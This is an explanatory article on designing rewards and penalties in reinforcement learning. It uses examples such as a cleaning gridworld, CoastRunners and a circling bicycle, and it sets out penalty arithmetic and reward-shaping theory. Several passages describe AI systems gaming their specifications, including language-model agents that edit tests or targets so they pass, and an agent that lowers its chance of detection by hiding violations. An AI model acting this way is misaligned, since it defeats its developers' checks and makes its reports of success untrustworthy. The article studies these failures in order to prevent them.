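# Designing rewards and penalties for safe reinforcement learning: proportionality, consistent goals and reward hacking

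## What rewards, penalties and reward hacking are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward next time. A penalty is a negative reward. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. They write a reward function, a rule that scores each step or outcome, and leave the training process to find behaviour that scores well, rather than spelling out the right behaviour step by step.

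The method is useful because people can often recognise a good result without knowing how to produce it. It goes wrong because training finds whatever behaviour earns a high reward, including behaviour that the reward function's author never thought of. A better learning algorithm may find loopholes that a poorer one would have missed.

### A cleaning robot

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a simulated cleaning robot simple enough to show all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. The robot is the agent, the part that acts, and its environment is a five-by-five floor. Four squares hold dirt and one holds a disposal bin. The state describes the current situation: what each square holds, where the robot is and whether it is carrying dirt. At each step the robot takes one of six actions. It can move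 in one of four directions, vacuum, or lay a rug over the dirt beneath it. Vacuuming picks up a load of dirt, or drops the load if the robot is on the bin. The robot can carry only one load at a time. After 40 steps the episode ends and the robot starts again on the same floor.

A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training adjusts that rule. Osei used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring. At first the robot chose every action at random. Over 300 episodes, the share of random actions fell to one in twenty, and the network's estimates determined the rest.

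What training tries to raise is the return, the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With the robot's discount factor of 0.95, a point ten steps away counts for 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and a point on the last of the 40 steps counts for about 0.14. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, discounting keeps the return finite when a task has no fixed end and favours policies that reach the goal quickly. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance of stopping at each step. At 0.95, the robot plans as if that chance were one in twenty, so it looks about 20 steps ahead.

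Discounting shrinks penalties as well as rewards, so delaying a penalty until the end of the episode can make it much weaker. If the robot does some damage on its first step but receives the penalty of 10 only on its last, the penalty counts for about 1.4 when the robot acts.

### The same scheme with a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, applies the same vocabulary to these models. The model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and the whole answer is a single action, so one prompt and one answer make a complete episode. A grader gives the answer one score at the end. Developers usually set the discount factor to 1, meaning no discounting, so that every token counts as part of the same action. When a model works through a task over many turns,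 the episode is longer and more like the robot's.

The robot began training with random moves, whereas developers begin with a model that already writes fluent text and has many abilities that further training could damage. They commonly subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the new policy drifts away from the starting model. The starting model is then the reference policy, a known and acceptable policy that the trained one should stay close to.

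*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of grader in current use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Its prediction becomes the reward. Other developers replace the human comparisons with the verdicts of an AI judge. For mathematics and programming, developers can use a cheaper automatic checker, which compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against a set of tests.

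### Proxy reward and true reward

None of these graders measures exactly what the developer wants. The true reward does, but it is often unavailable during training, so training uses a measurable stand-in called the proxy reward. Wang and colleagues describe a different gap between the two for each kind of grader. A reward model built from human preferences can favour an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, because those features often appeared in the answers people approved of in the training data. An AI judge passes on its own blind spots. A checker tests only the final result, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

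The cleaning robot was designed to have such a gap. Its proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that do not read as dirty, up to a maximum of 24, including those where a rug covers the dirt. The true reward counts loads of dirt delivered to the bin. Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random floor plans. The policy that covered dirt with rugs scored 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing. The policy that put dirt in the bin scored almost the same, 23.9, and delivered 3.6 of the four loads on average.

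Osei then trained the network on one floor plan for 500 episodes. It earned a point whenever the count rose by one, plus small rewards for approaching dirt or the bin (reward shaping, which steers learning towards the main goal). The trained robot finished with a count of 23 and no deliveries, because covering dirt and vacuuming it each raise the count by one, while a trip to the bin uses up steps without raising it. Since the loophole was planted, the experiment shows how a gap between the two rewards can affect behaviour, but not how common such gaps are.

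Ten years earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described the same robot as a thought experiment. An office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes might cover them up or close its eyes. If it earned reward for each mess cleaned, it might make more messes. A robot that cleans more also uses more bleach, but if it earned reward for using bleach, it might pour the bleach down the drain. Bleach use would then no longer indicate how much the robot had cleaned. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

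Language models can exploit a reward in much the same way. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an arithmetic task in which the model must reach a target number from a given set of numbers. The model writes its solution in one file, and a second file holds the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which the model never receives in training, depends on whether the answer solves the original problem. The model can get the proxy reward without the true one by changing the target to something trivial or by editing the test so that it always passes.

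### Specification gaming and reward hacking

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gave the usual definition of the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their everyday example is a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets marks for the right answers without learning anything. In their view, the fault lies in the task specification rather than the learning algorithm.

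The boundary between specification gaming and reward hacking is less settled. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) introduces the two as synonyms and then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues mathematically define reward hacking as cases where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. But Laidlaw and colleagues point out in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that a definition has to specify which measures count as reasonable proxies. It also has to specify how low the true reward must fall before a disappointing result counts as a hack.

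With language models, people use "reward hacking" to mean two different things, which *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates. In the first, training reinforces behaviour that the reward function scores highly but the developers did not want, such as flattery when the grader favours it. In the second, a model cheats on a task it has been given, for instance by overwriting the tests that check its code. This can happen long after training has ended, with no reward at stake. The two often occur together, since training that rewards cheating tends to produce a model that cheats. But the post also points to models that learned to cheat on tasks from documents about reward hacking, with no faulty reward involved.

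From here on, specification gaming is the broad term for any system meeting an objective as written without achieving its purpose. Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system trained on a reward, where the proxy reward is high or rising while the true reward is low or falling. A finished model that cheats on an unfamiliar test is gaming the specification, but we can call this reward hacking only if we know something about the reward it learned from. Reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the sensor or program that produces its reward, counts as a form of reward hacking, as it does for Skalse and colleagues.

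### The CoastRunners boat race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known case of reward hacking in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

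The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Although the agent was not racing, it earned on average 20 percent more of the proxy reward, the game score, than human players did. It also scored more than a boat could by completing the course in the normal way.

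Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could rate its episodes. Or it could train on many racing games and learn the goal they share. Clark and Amodei warned that an agent trained on games with only small penalties for leaving the road might also treat leaving the road as minor in a setting where the stakes were far higher.

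That warning is about the size of a penalty, and the first question about the boat is how large each reward and penalty should be. The boat earned nothing for progress along the course, and the reward from hitting targets more than made up for any time it lost to fires and collisions. A reward for finishing might have helped, but how large it would need to be depends on how long the boat can keep circling. Leaving something out of a reward function also gives it a value of zero. Amodei and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and so will probably knock over a vase in its path. The broken vase is a side effect, a change to the surroundings that the task did not require.

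Hitting targets and finishing the race go together well enough for someone steering down the course, which is presumably why the assumption looked safe, but the two goals conflict in the lagoon. Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as badly designed reward shaping, since rewards meant to guide a system can change which policy is best. OpenAI's account differs slightly, saying that the targets were part of the game's ordinary scoring system, which the researchers used unchanged. Either way, the goals conflicted only over behaviour that nobody had considered.

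A designer can also set limits that hold regardless of the reward. Instead of subtracting reward for each collision, the designer can count collisions separately, as a cost, and require the policy to keep that count below a fixed level. This requirement is called a constraint, and hitting more targets can't make up for violating it. But a constraint covers only what its author thought to count. A boat that circled the lagoon without any collisions would have satisfied the limit on collisions.

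Ten years later, these questions apply to much more than games. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, begins with the boat and goes on to describe AI agents that write the expected answers to automated tests directly into their code.

Several kinds of evidence bear on all three questions, and each is useful for different things. Theorems establish what must happen under their assumptions, whichever learning algorithm is used, but a real system may not meet those assumptions. In a simulated world like the cleaning robot's, researchers can write down the true reward and measure the gap exactly, but that world is much simpler than a real one. Experiments with language models are closer to the systems people use, but researchers often have to estimate the true reward. Studies of how people write reward functions help show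 where the mistakes originate. Records of specification gaming show that it happens without anyone planting a loophole, but they can't be used to work out how often, because people record only the cases they notice.

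## Theory: how large a penalty has to be

Training compares returns with one another, so the effect of a penalty depends on its size relative to the other rewards. Doubling every reward and penalty doubles every return and leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding a fixed amount to the reward at every step also leaves the best policy unchanged if all episodes have the same length. If an action ends the episode early, a penalty at every step makes that action more attractive, and a bonus at every step makes it less attractive.

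### Three penalties that fail

A delivery robot might lose 1 point per step, to discourage dawdling, and 10 points for a crash, which ends the episode. If its trip takes 20 steps, then ignoring discounting, completing the trip gives a return of −20, while driving into a wall on the first step gives −11, so the best policy is to crash. Multiplying both penalties by ten changes the returns to −200 and −110, so crashing is still better. Either a crash penalty above 19 or a reward above 9 for arriving would fix the problem. For a 40-step trip, those thresholds rise to 39 and 29, so a penalty that works on the test route can fail on a longer one.

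Discounting can make a large penalty too small to deter an agent if the penalty comes late. Suppose an agent gains one point by skipping a safety check, which causes an accident 500 steps later with a penalty of 100. At a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty counts for only 100 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7, when the agent acts, so skipping the check still gives the higher return. The designer would have to set the penalty at about 15,200 for it to count as 100 when the agent decides. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 makes the original penalty count for about 61, but it also changes how the agent weighs everything else in its future. Penalizing the skipped check itself is usually simpler.

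A penalty can also be large enough to deter one violation but too small to deter several. Suppose each violation gains the agent 3 points, and an episode containing any violation incurs a flat penalty of 5. One violation leaves the agent 2 points worse off, but two leave it 1 point better off and ten leave it 25 points better off, because violations after the first add no further penalty. The best policy is then either never to break the rule or to break it as often as the episode allows. Subtracting 5 points for each violation instead makes every violation a net loss of 2.

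### When violations go unnoticed

All of this assumes that the penalty always arrives. Usually something has to detect the violation first. Let g be what the agent gains by breaking the rule, compared with honest work, let q be the chance of detection and let P be the penalty. A violation changes the expected return by g − qP, so breaking the rule is a losing policy only if

qP > g, or equivalently P > g/q.

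Consider a coding agent that earns 1 point when its program passes the tests. Honest work passes 60 percent of the time, and editing the tests always passes, so cheating gains 0.4 on average. If a reviewer catches one cheat in ten, the penalty has to exceed 4. On harder tasks, where honest work passes only 5 percent of the time, cheating gains 0.95 and the penalty has to exceed 9.5. A penalty of 5 would therefore stop cheating on the ordinary tasks and leave it profitable on the hard ones. If the reviewer catches only one cheat in a hundred, the figure for hard tasks is 95. (If the reviewer also takes back the point for passing, each of these thresholds falls by 1.)

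Economists use the same product, the chance of a penalty times its size, to analyse crime. Stigler (1970) wrote in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that, to a first approximation, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a certain fine of $100. Becker (1974) pointed out in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, that if offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest system catches almost no offenders and punishes the few it catches extremely heavily.

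Although standard reinforcement learning also maximizes the average return, a higher penalty may not make up for fewer reviewers in practice. A person can read the law beforehand, but a policy normally learns about a penalty by incurring it. Suppose a reviewer catches one cheat in a thousand and the agent cheats once in each of 500 training episodes. The chance that it is never penalized is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. In those runs, the penalty has no effect on training, however large it is.

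False alarms weaken a penalty too. If honest work triggers the penalty with probability f, then honesty also carries an expected penalty, and the condition becomes (q − f)P > g. With a 10 percent chance of catching a cheat, a 5 percent chance of accusing an honest program and a gain of 0.4, the penalty has to exceed 8 instead of 4. If f is at least as large as q, no penalty is large enough. Stigler similarly argued that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the difference in expected punishment between offending and not offending.

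The detection probability q is also not always constant, because an agent that can hide its violations can lower it. Each percentage point by which q falls reduces the expected penalty for a violation by 0.01P, so a larger penalty strengthens the incentive to hide violations as well as the incentive to avoid them. A designer who relies only on the size of the penalty is assuming that the agent can't find a way to hide.

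### Wrong answers and the t/(1 − t) rule

For one common task, we can calculate a penalty exactly proportional to the harm. A language model answering a question scores 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −L for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is higher than the score for abstaining when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

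Now suppose the developer wants an answer only when the model's confidence exceeds some threshold t. Setting L/(1 + L) equal to t and solving for L gives

L = t/(1 − t).

With this penalty, the expected score for answering is (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. The penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 for a threshold of 0.75 and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for a threshold of 0.9. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

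| Threshold t | Penalty L | 70% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The penalty is proportional to the harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the developer sets L to 9, which gives the 90 percent threshold. The right ratio varies by question because some wrong answers do more harm than others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a false figure for how much weight an elevator can carry.

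The top row of the table is ordinary accuracy, which most tests of language models use. It has no penalty for errors, so a guess can only raise the score. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

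The idea is much older than language models. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the cost-based treatment of abstaining to Chow (1970). That paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may decline to classify an input. Kalai and colleagues extend the idea by stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can adjust its caution to the penalty without having to discover it by trial and error.

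They also show that a developer can get the same behaviour without negative scores by giving 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t recovers the original scores of 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t). The shift doesn't change the best behaviour here because every question is an episode of one step. For example, a model that gets 0.75 points for abstaining and 0 for an error has the same reason to abstain as one that gets 0 for abstaining and loses 3 points for an error.

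The arithmetic depends on p being accurate. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classifiers, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Suppose a model estimates that its answers are 95 percent likely to be right, but only 80 percent are. At a penalty of 9, the estimated result is a gain of half a point per answer, while the actual result is an average loss of one point.

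Kalai and colleagues saw a loss of this kind when they asked four leading models 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with scoring rules in the prompt equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9. All four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time. The models were given these rules only in the prompt, and a later section covers training on them.

### When a finite penalty is enough

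A developer may accept some wrong answers, but the designer of a car that might hit a pedestrian wants a policy that never does. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a short argument that a finite penalty can guarantee this. They call a state irrecoverable if the disaster hasn't happened yet but no action can prevent it, as when a car is going too fast to stop before it hits someone. They assume that from any irrecoverable state the disaster follows within some fixed number of steps, H.

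Suppose the car can earn between 0 and 1 point per step, the discount factor is 0.99 and H is 10. A car that enters an irrecoverable state can collect at most ten more points before the crash, worth about 9.6 after discounting. A car that stays safe might earn nothing at all. To make even the dullest safe future better than the most rewarding doomed one, the penalty has to be worth more than 9.6 at the moment of choice. Since it arrives ten steps later, it has to exceed about 10.6. In general, if the agent stays in the unsafe state for ever and loses C at every step there, it is enough that

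C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a step. In the example C has to exceed 0.106, which adds up to the same 10.6 over an endless discounted future. The dependence on H is steep. If disaster can take 100 steps to arrive, the equivalent single penalty is about 173, and at 500 steps it is about 15,000.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general theorem. Under its conditions, there is a finite threshold, and with any penalty above it, every optimal policy avoids failure and has the highest return of any policy that does so. Raising the penalty further does not change which policies are optimal, because it lowers only the returns of policies that fail.

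The result from Thomas and colleagues depends on four conditions. In its basic form, it assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agent must start somewhere from which it can avoid failure forever. Once failure becomes inevitable, it must happen within a fixed time. Finally, the designer must want no failures at all.

Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, gains 1 point per unit of time while falling off the near end, and breaks when it hits the floor. If the shelf takes five units of time to cross and discounting shrinks rewards by a factor of about 2.7 per unit, the threshold penalty is 4.4 when the fall takes one unit and 39 when it takes three. They suggest penalising the earlier of two linked failures, which here would be leaving the shelf rather than hitting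 the floor.

In their satellite simulation, rewards meant to help the satellite learn could greatly increase the penalty needed for failure, even though the definition of failure stayed the same. The satellite fails if it crashes into the planet or drifts out of radio range. When it earned a point for resting at the right height and nothing elsewhere, any penalty above zero was enough. They then gave the point for being near the right height at any speed, so a satellite on its way to failing could still collect points, and the required penalty rose to 111. When they instead deducted points for moving fast and using the thruster, it was 136.

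The argument that a safe policy never incurs the penalty no longer holds when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose that even careful driving ends in a crash once in 1,000 trips, that a completed trip is worth 50 points and that parking is worth 0. A crash penalty of 10,000 points lowers the careful driver's average reward by 10 points per trip, so driving is still worthwhile. A penalty of 100,000 lowers it by 100 points per trip, so the best policy is to stay parked. Massiani and colleagues likewise expect penalties to harm the policy's performance on the task when nothing can rule out failure.

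A designer who will tolerate a small risk also has a problem, because no penalty makes a small risk the single best choice. The best policy takes the risk if the penalty is below break-even and avoids it entirely if the penalty is above. Exactly at break-even, every level of risk gives the same return. A limit on the risk itself may work better, and is covered in the section on constraints.

### The minmax penalty and the cost of overshooting

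Since disaster is sometimes unavoidable, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, ask for less than perfect safety. They count a policy as safe if it makes the chance of reaching an unsafe state as low as the environment allows, and look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe in this sense. They call it the minmax penalty. Written as a positive number, and leaving aside a minimum that rarely matters, it is

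(R_max − R_min) × D/C.

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a step. D, the diameter, is the longest average time a policy takes to finish an episode, among policies that do finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It runs from 0, where actions make no difference, to 1.

This closely resembles the rule for imperfect detection, where q times the penalty had to exceed g. A riskier policy can gain at most the range of rewards multiplied by the length of the episode, and it raises the chance of incurring the penalty by at least C. So C times the penalty has to exceed that maximum gain.

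Their smallest example has an unsafe state one step from the start and a goal two steps away, with a cost of 1 for each step. If the penalty for the unsafe state is only 1, the best policy enters it because that is the quickest way to finish. Without randomness, D is 2 and C is 1, so the penalty has to exceed 2. If each of the two opening actions has the other's effect a quarter of the time, and the final step to the goal fails equally often, C falls to 0.5 and the minmax penalty doubles to 4. As this probability approaches one half, the penalty grows without limit.

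The result assumes no discounting and that entering an unsafe state ends the episode. The theorem also claims that any penalty below the minmax value leaves the best policy unsafe, whatever the task's rewards are, which seems too strong. If the delivery robot gets 50 points for completing its 20-step trip, finishing scores higher than crashing even with no crash penalty. The formula gives 51 × 20 = 1,020 for that task, so this value is not the minimum penalty needed.

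 The formula is better understood as a penalty large enough for every task whose rewards stay within the given range.

Computing C and D exactly would mean examining every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. It keeps track of the highest and lowest values it has predicted for any state, and uses the gap between them as the penalty. (Methods that adjust a multiplier until a constraint holds also set the price during training; they come later.)

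Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested a learned penalty on a small grid with a patch of lava. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 points per step, and each of its moves had a one-in-four chance of being replaced by a random one. They also tested fixed lava penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties produced policies that ended in the lava, while large ones made learning take longer. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed reasonably well, and it grew when they made the grid more random.

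This is consistent with the finding that larger penalties don't harm the optimum, because Massiani and colleagues' proof is about the best policy, while the lava experiment measures how long a learner takes to find a good one. They also warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. An agent that loses 10,000 points on an early mistake may avoid everything nearby, including the route to the goal.

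They also don't establish whether their guarantee holds when a neural network estimates the values, since adjusting the network's estimate for a dangerous state can change its estimates for safe ones. Most current systems use neural networks. For these, the theorem is a reason to expect that a large enough penalty exists, and the practical advice is to set the penalty not far above the smallest one that works.

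### Why worse acts should cost more

So far one penalty has covered every kind of failure. Economists argue against this on the grounds of marginal deterrence, the idea that the difference between two punishments is what deters the worse act. Stigler observed that if a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. If minor assault and murder both carry the death penalty, an attacker has no further reason to stop short of killing. The flat penalty per episode has the same defect, because a second violation adds nothing to the penalty.

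This theory applies to reinforcement learning by analogy, since Becker and Stigler wrote about people, who know roughly what the legal penalties are and choose whether to risk them. The comparison of expected gain with expected penalty still applies, because it is a comparison of returns, but much of the rest does not. For example, Becker's best punishments depend on the cost of police and prisons. A designer can subtract points for free, although detecting violations may be expensive.

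Penalties need to be graded by severity when a robot may have to choose between two kinds of damage. Suppose scratching a wall saves it time worth 1 point and knocking over a shelf saves it 5, and the designer, who can detect both, sets a penalty of 6 points for either. Compared with careful driving, the scratch loses 5 points and the shelf loses 1, so the best policy does neither. If the careful route is blocked and the robot has to do one or the other, it knocks over the shelf. Raising the penalty for the shelf to 12 makes that a loss of 7, so the robot scratches the wall instead. In general, when one act is worse than another, its expected penalty has to be higher by more than the extra gain it brings.

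This is consistent with the finite-penalty theorem, under which one flat penalty is enough, because the theorem covers agents that can avoid all failure. Graded penalties help when some harm happens anyway because of bad luck, a half-trained policy or a task with no harmless option, all of which are ordinary conditions for a real system. A designer can also lose the grading by accident. If the training program replaces every reward below −10 with −10, penalties of 20 and 200 have the same effect.

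How closely the penalty should match the harm depends on what the designer wants. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show that when detection is certain and fines cost nothing to impose, the best fine equals the harm. People then do the harmful act only when they gain more from it than others lose. If a designer sets the penalty for scratches this way, the agent will scratch things whenever the time saved is worth more than the damage to the paint. That is sensible for scratches, but the penalty for an injury should exceed the value of the time saved, however much time that is.

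*Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) studies acts of varying harmfulness when authorities monitor all of them at the same rate but can punish each differently. It finds that for the less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. This result depends on the costs of enforcement, so it applies only loosely to training. Still, a designer with an unreliable detector has a similar reason to ignore the smallest violations, because penalizing them mostly adds false alarms on honest work.

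## Theory: keeping several goals consistent in one reward

Most reward functions add up several terms. Some are helper rewards, used in reward shaping, and others represent goals that matter in their own right, such as safety and speed. A helper reward is consistent with the main goal if adding it leaves the best policy unchanged. There is no such test for competing goals, because the designer first has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another.

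### Helper rewards and the circling bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent then rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each lap it gained reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away.

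Klassen shows the fault with a simple example, a bicycle on a short track. The bicycle passes through four places in a row, and moving from the fourth to the goal earns 100 points. Every other move loses 1 point. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move forward from one place to the next. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so going forward and back again earns 1 point. Without discounting, each loop adds another point, so looping forever earns more than reaching the goal, however large the reward there.

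With discounting, whether the bonus does harm depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, starting from the first place, looping forever is worth about 51 points and riding straight to the goal about 103, so the bonus does no harm. At 0.999, looping is worth about 501 points and riding to the goal about 106, so the agent does better by looping.

The remedy is to charge as much for retreat as the designer pays for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. The helper reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

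F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever potential the designer chooses, adding F to the main reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged.

The proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. If an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the helper rewards add this to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the two terms in Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the episode never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. If the episode does end, the designer can set the potential of every final state to zero. In both cases, the helper rewards add −Φ(s₀) to the return. This amount depends only on where the agent started, so it is the same for every policy and doesn't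 change their order.

On Klassen's track, the designer can give the first place a potential of −9, the next two −6 and −3, and the fourth place and the goal 0. A move forward still earns 2 points, but a move back now costs 4, so a loop loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added any bonus. Every route to the goal returns 9 points more than before, so going straight there returns 106 instead of 97. The agent can't raise its return by going round a loop, although single steps around it can still earn positive helper rewards, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

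The condition on final states is easy to overlook. Suppose a delivery robot gains 2 points of potential for each square it moves towards a door, and crashes after 15 squares. Unless the potential drops to zero at the crash, the robot keeps 30 points that it would have lost by turning back and parking at its base. The helper reward then makes crashing more attractive, even though it correctly subtracts points for every square the robot moves back.

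The theorem also has a converse. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* describes potential-based rewards as the only safe additions unless the designer knows more about the task. *Robusta* (2021) states more precisely that for any helper reward of another form, there is some environment and some main reward for which every best policy under the combined reward is suboptimal under the main one. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task, as the uncorrected bonus on the track was at a discount factor of 0.99. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. A designer who relies on an exception like this has to check it again whenever the task changes.

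A potential affects how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner with these helper rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potentials as its estimates of future reward. So the potential works like a first guess about how good each state is, which experience can correct. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that this exact equivalence carries over to neural networks. The ideal guess would be the highest return available from each state, but a designer who knew that would not need to train the agent. For a grid on which moves succeed about 80 percent of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated this return as the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

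Later researchers extended the method to potentials that change during training, but not every extension kept the guarantee. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), one group published a way in 2015 to convert any helper reward into a potential-based one, but another group showed in 2022 that the conversion could change the best policy. The second group's method shrinks the helper rewards until they have no effect by the end of training.

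A correct helper reward leaves the best policy for the main reward unchanged, so it can't fix a main reward that is wrong. In CoastRunners, if the game score is the main reward and circling in the lagoon is the best way to raise it, circling remains the best policy after any potential-based bonus for progress along the course is added. If the main goal is instead to finish the race and the targets are only helpers, as Krakovna and colleagues see them, the theorem does identify the fault, which is that the boat gained points at each target and lost none when the target reappeared.

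The theorem also implies that potential-based helper rewards would not have made the satellite need a larger failure penalty, because they change every policy's return by the same amount.

### Weighted sums and the policies they miss

When two goals both matter for their own sake, the usual method is to score them separately and add the scores:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much of one goal the agent should give up for the other. If the reward subtracts 50 points for a collision and 1 point for each minute of delay, the agent's best policy is to accept a collision when doing so saves more than 50 minutes. Because a return is a sum of rewards, a policy's total return is the same weighted sum of its returns on the separate goals.

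Suppose a hospital robot can serve only the east ward, serve only the west ward, or alternate between them. Serving only one ward scores 10 points there and 0 in the other. Alternating scores 4 in each because the robot loses time in the corridor. If the east ward has weight w and the west ward has weight 1 − w, the weighted scores are 10w for serving only the east ward, 10(1 − w) for serving only the west ward and 4 for alternating. Either 10w or 10(1 − w) is always at least 5, so no choice of weights gives alternating the highest score.

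If alternating had scored 6 in each ward, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected it. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another. All three of the robot's policies are on it. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a weighted sum can miss policies where this front is concave. The alternating policy is on a concave part of the front.

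The robot could also toss a coin each morning and serve one ward all day. It would then average 5 points in each ward, which beats alternating in both. A designer who cares about long-run averages therefore loses nothing when the weighted sum rules out alternating. But the coin toss leaves one ward with nothing every day, and only alternating serves both wards on the same day. Standard reinforcement learning ignores this difference because it maximises the average.

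Weights are also a poor way to get the coin toss. With equal weights, the coin toss ties with serving only the east ward and serving only the west. With any other weights, the best policy is to serve only one ward.

A designer who wants the robot to serve both wards every day can give it one reward for the whole day, equal to the smaller of the two wards' totals. Alternating then earns 4, and all the other policies earn 0. The reward is still a single number, but the robot's state has to include both running totals so that it can tell which ward is behind.

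### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

Researchers have long asked whether a single number can capture every goal. In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it as one of the field's dogmas.

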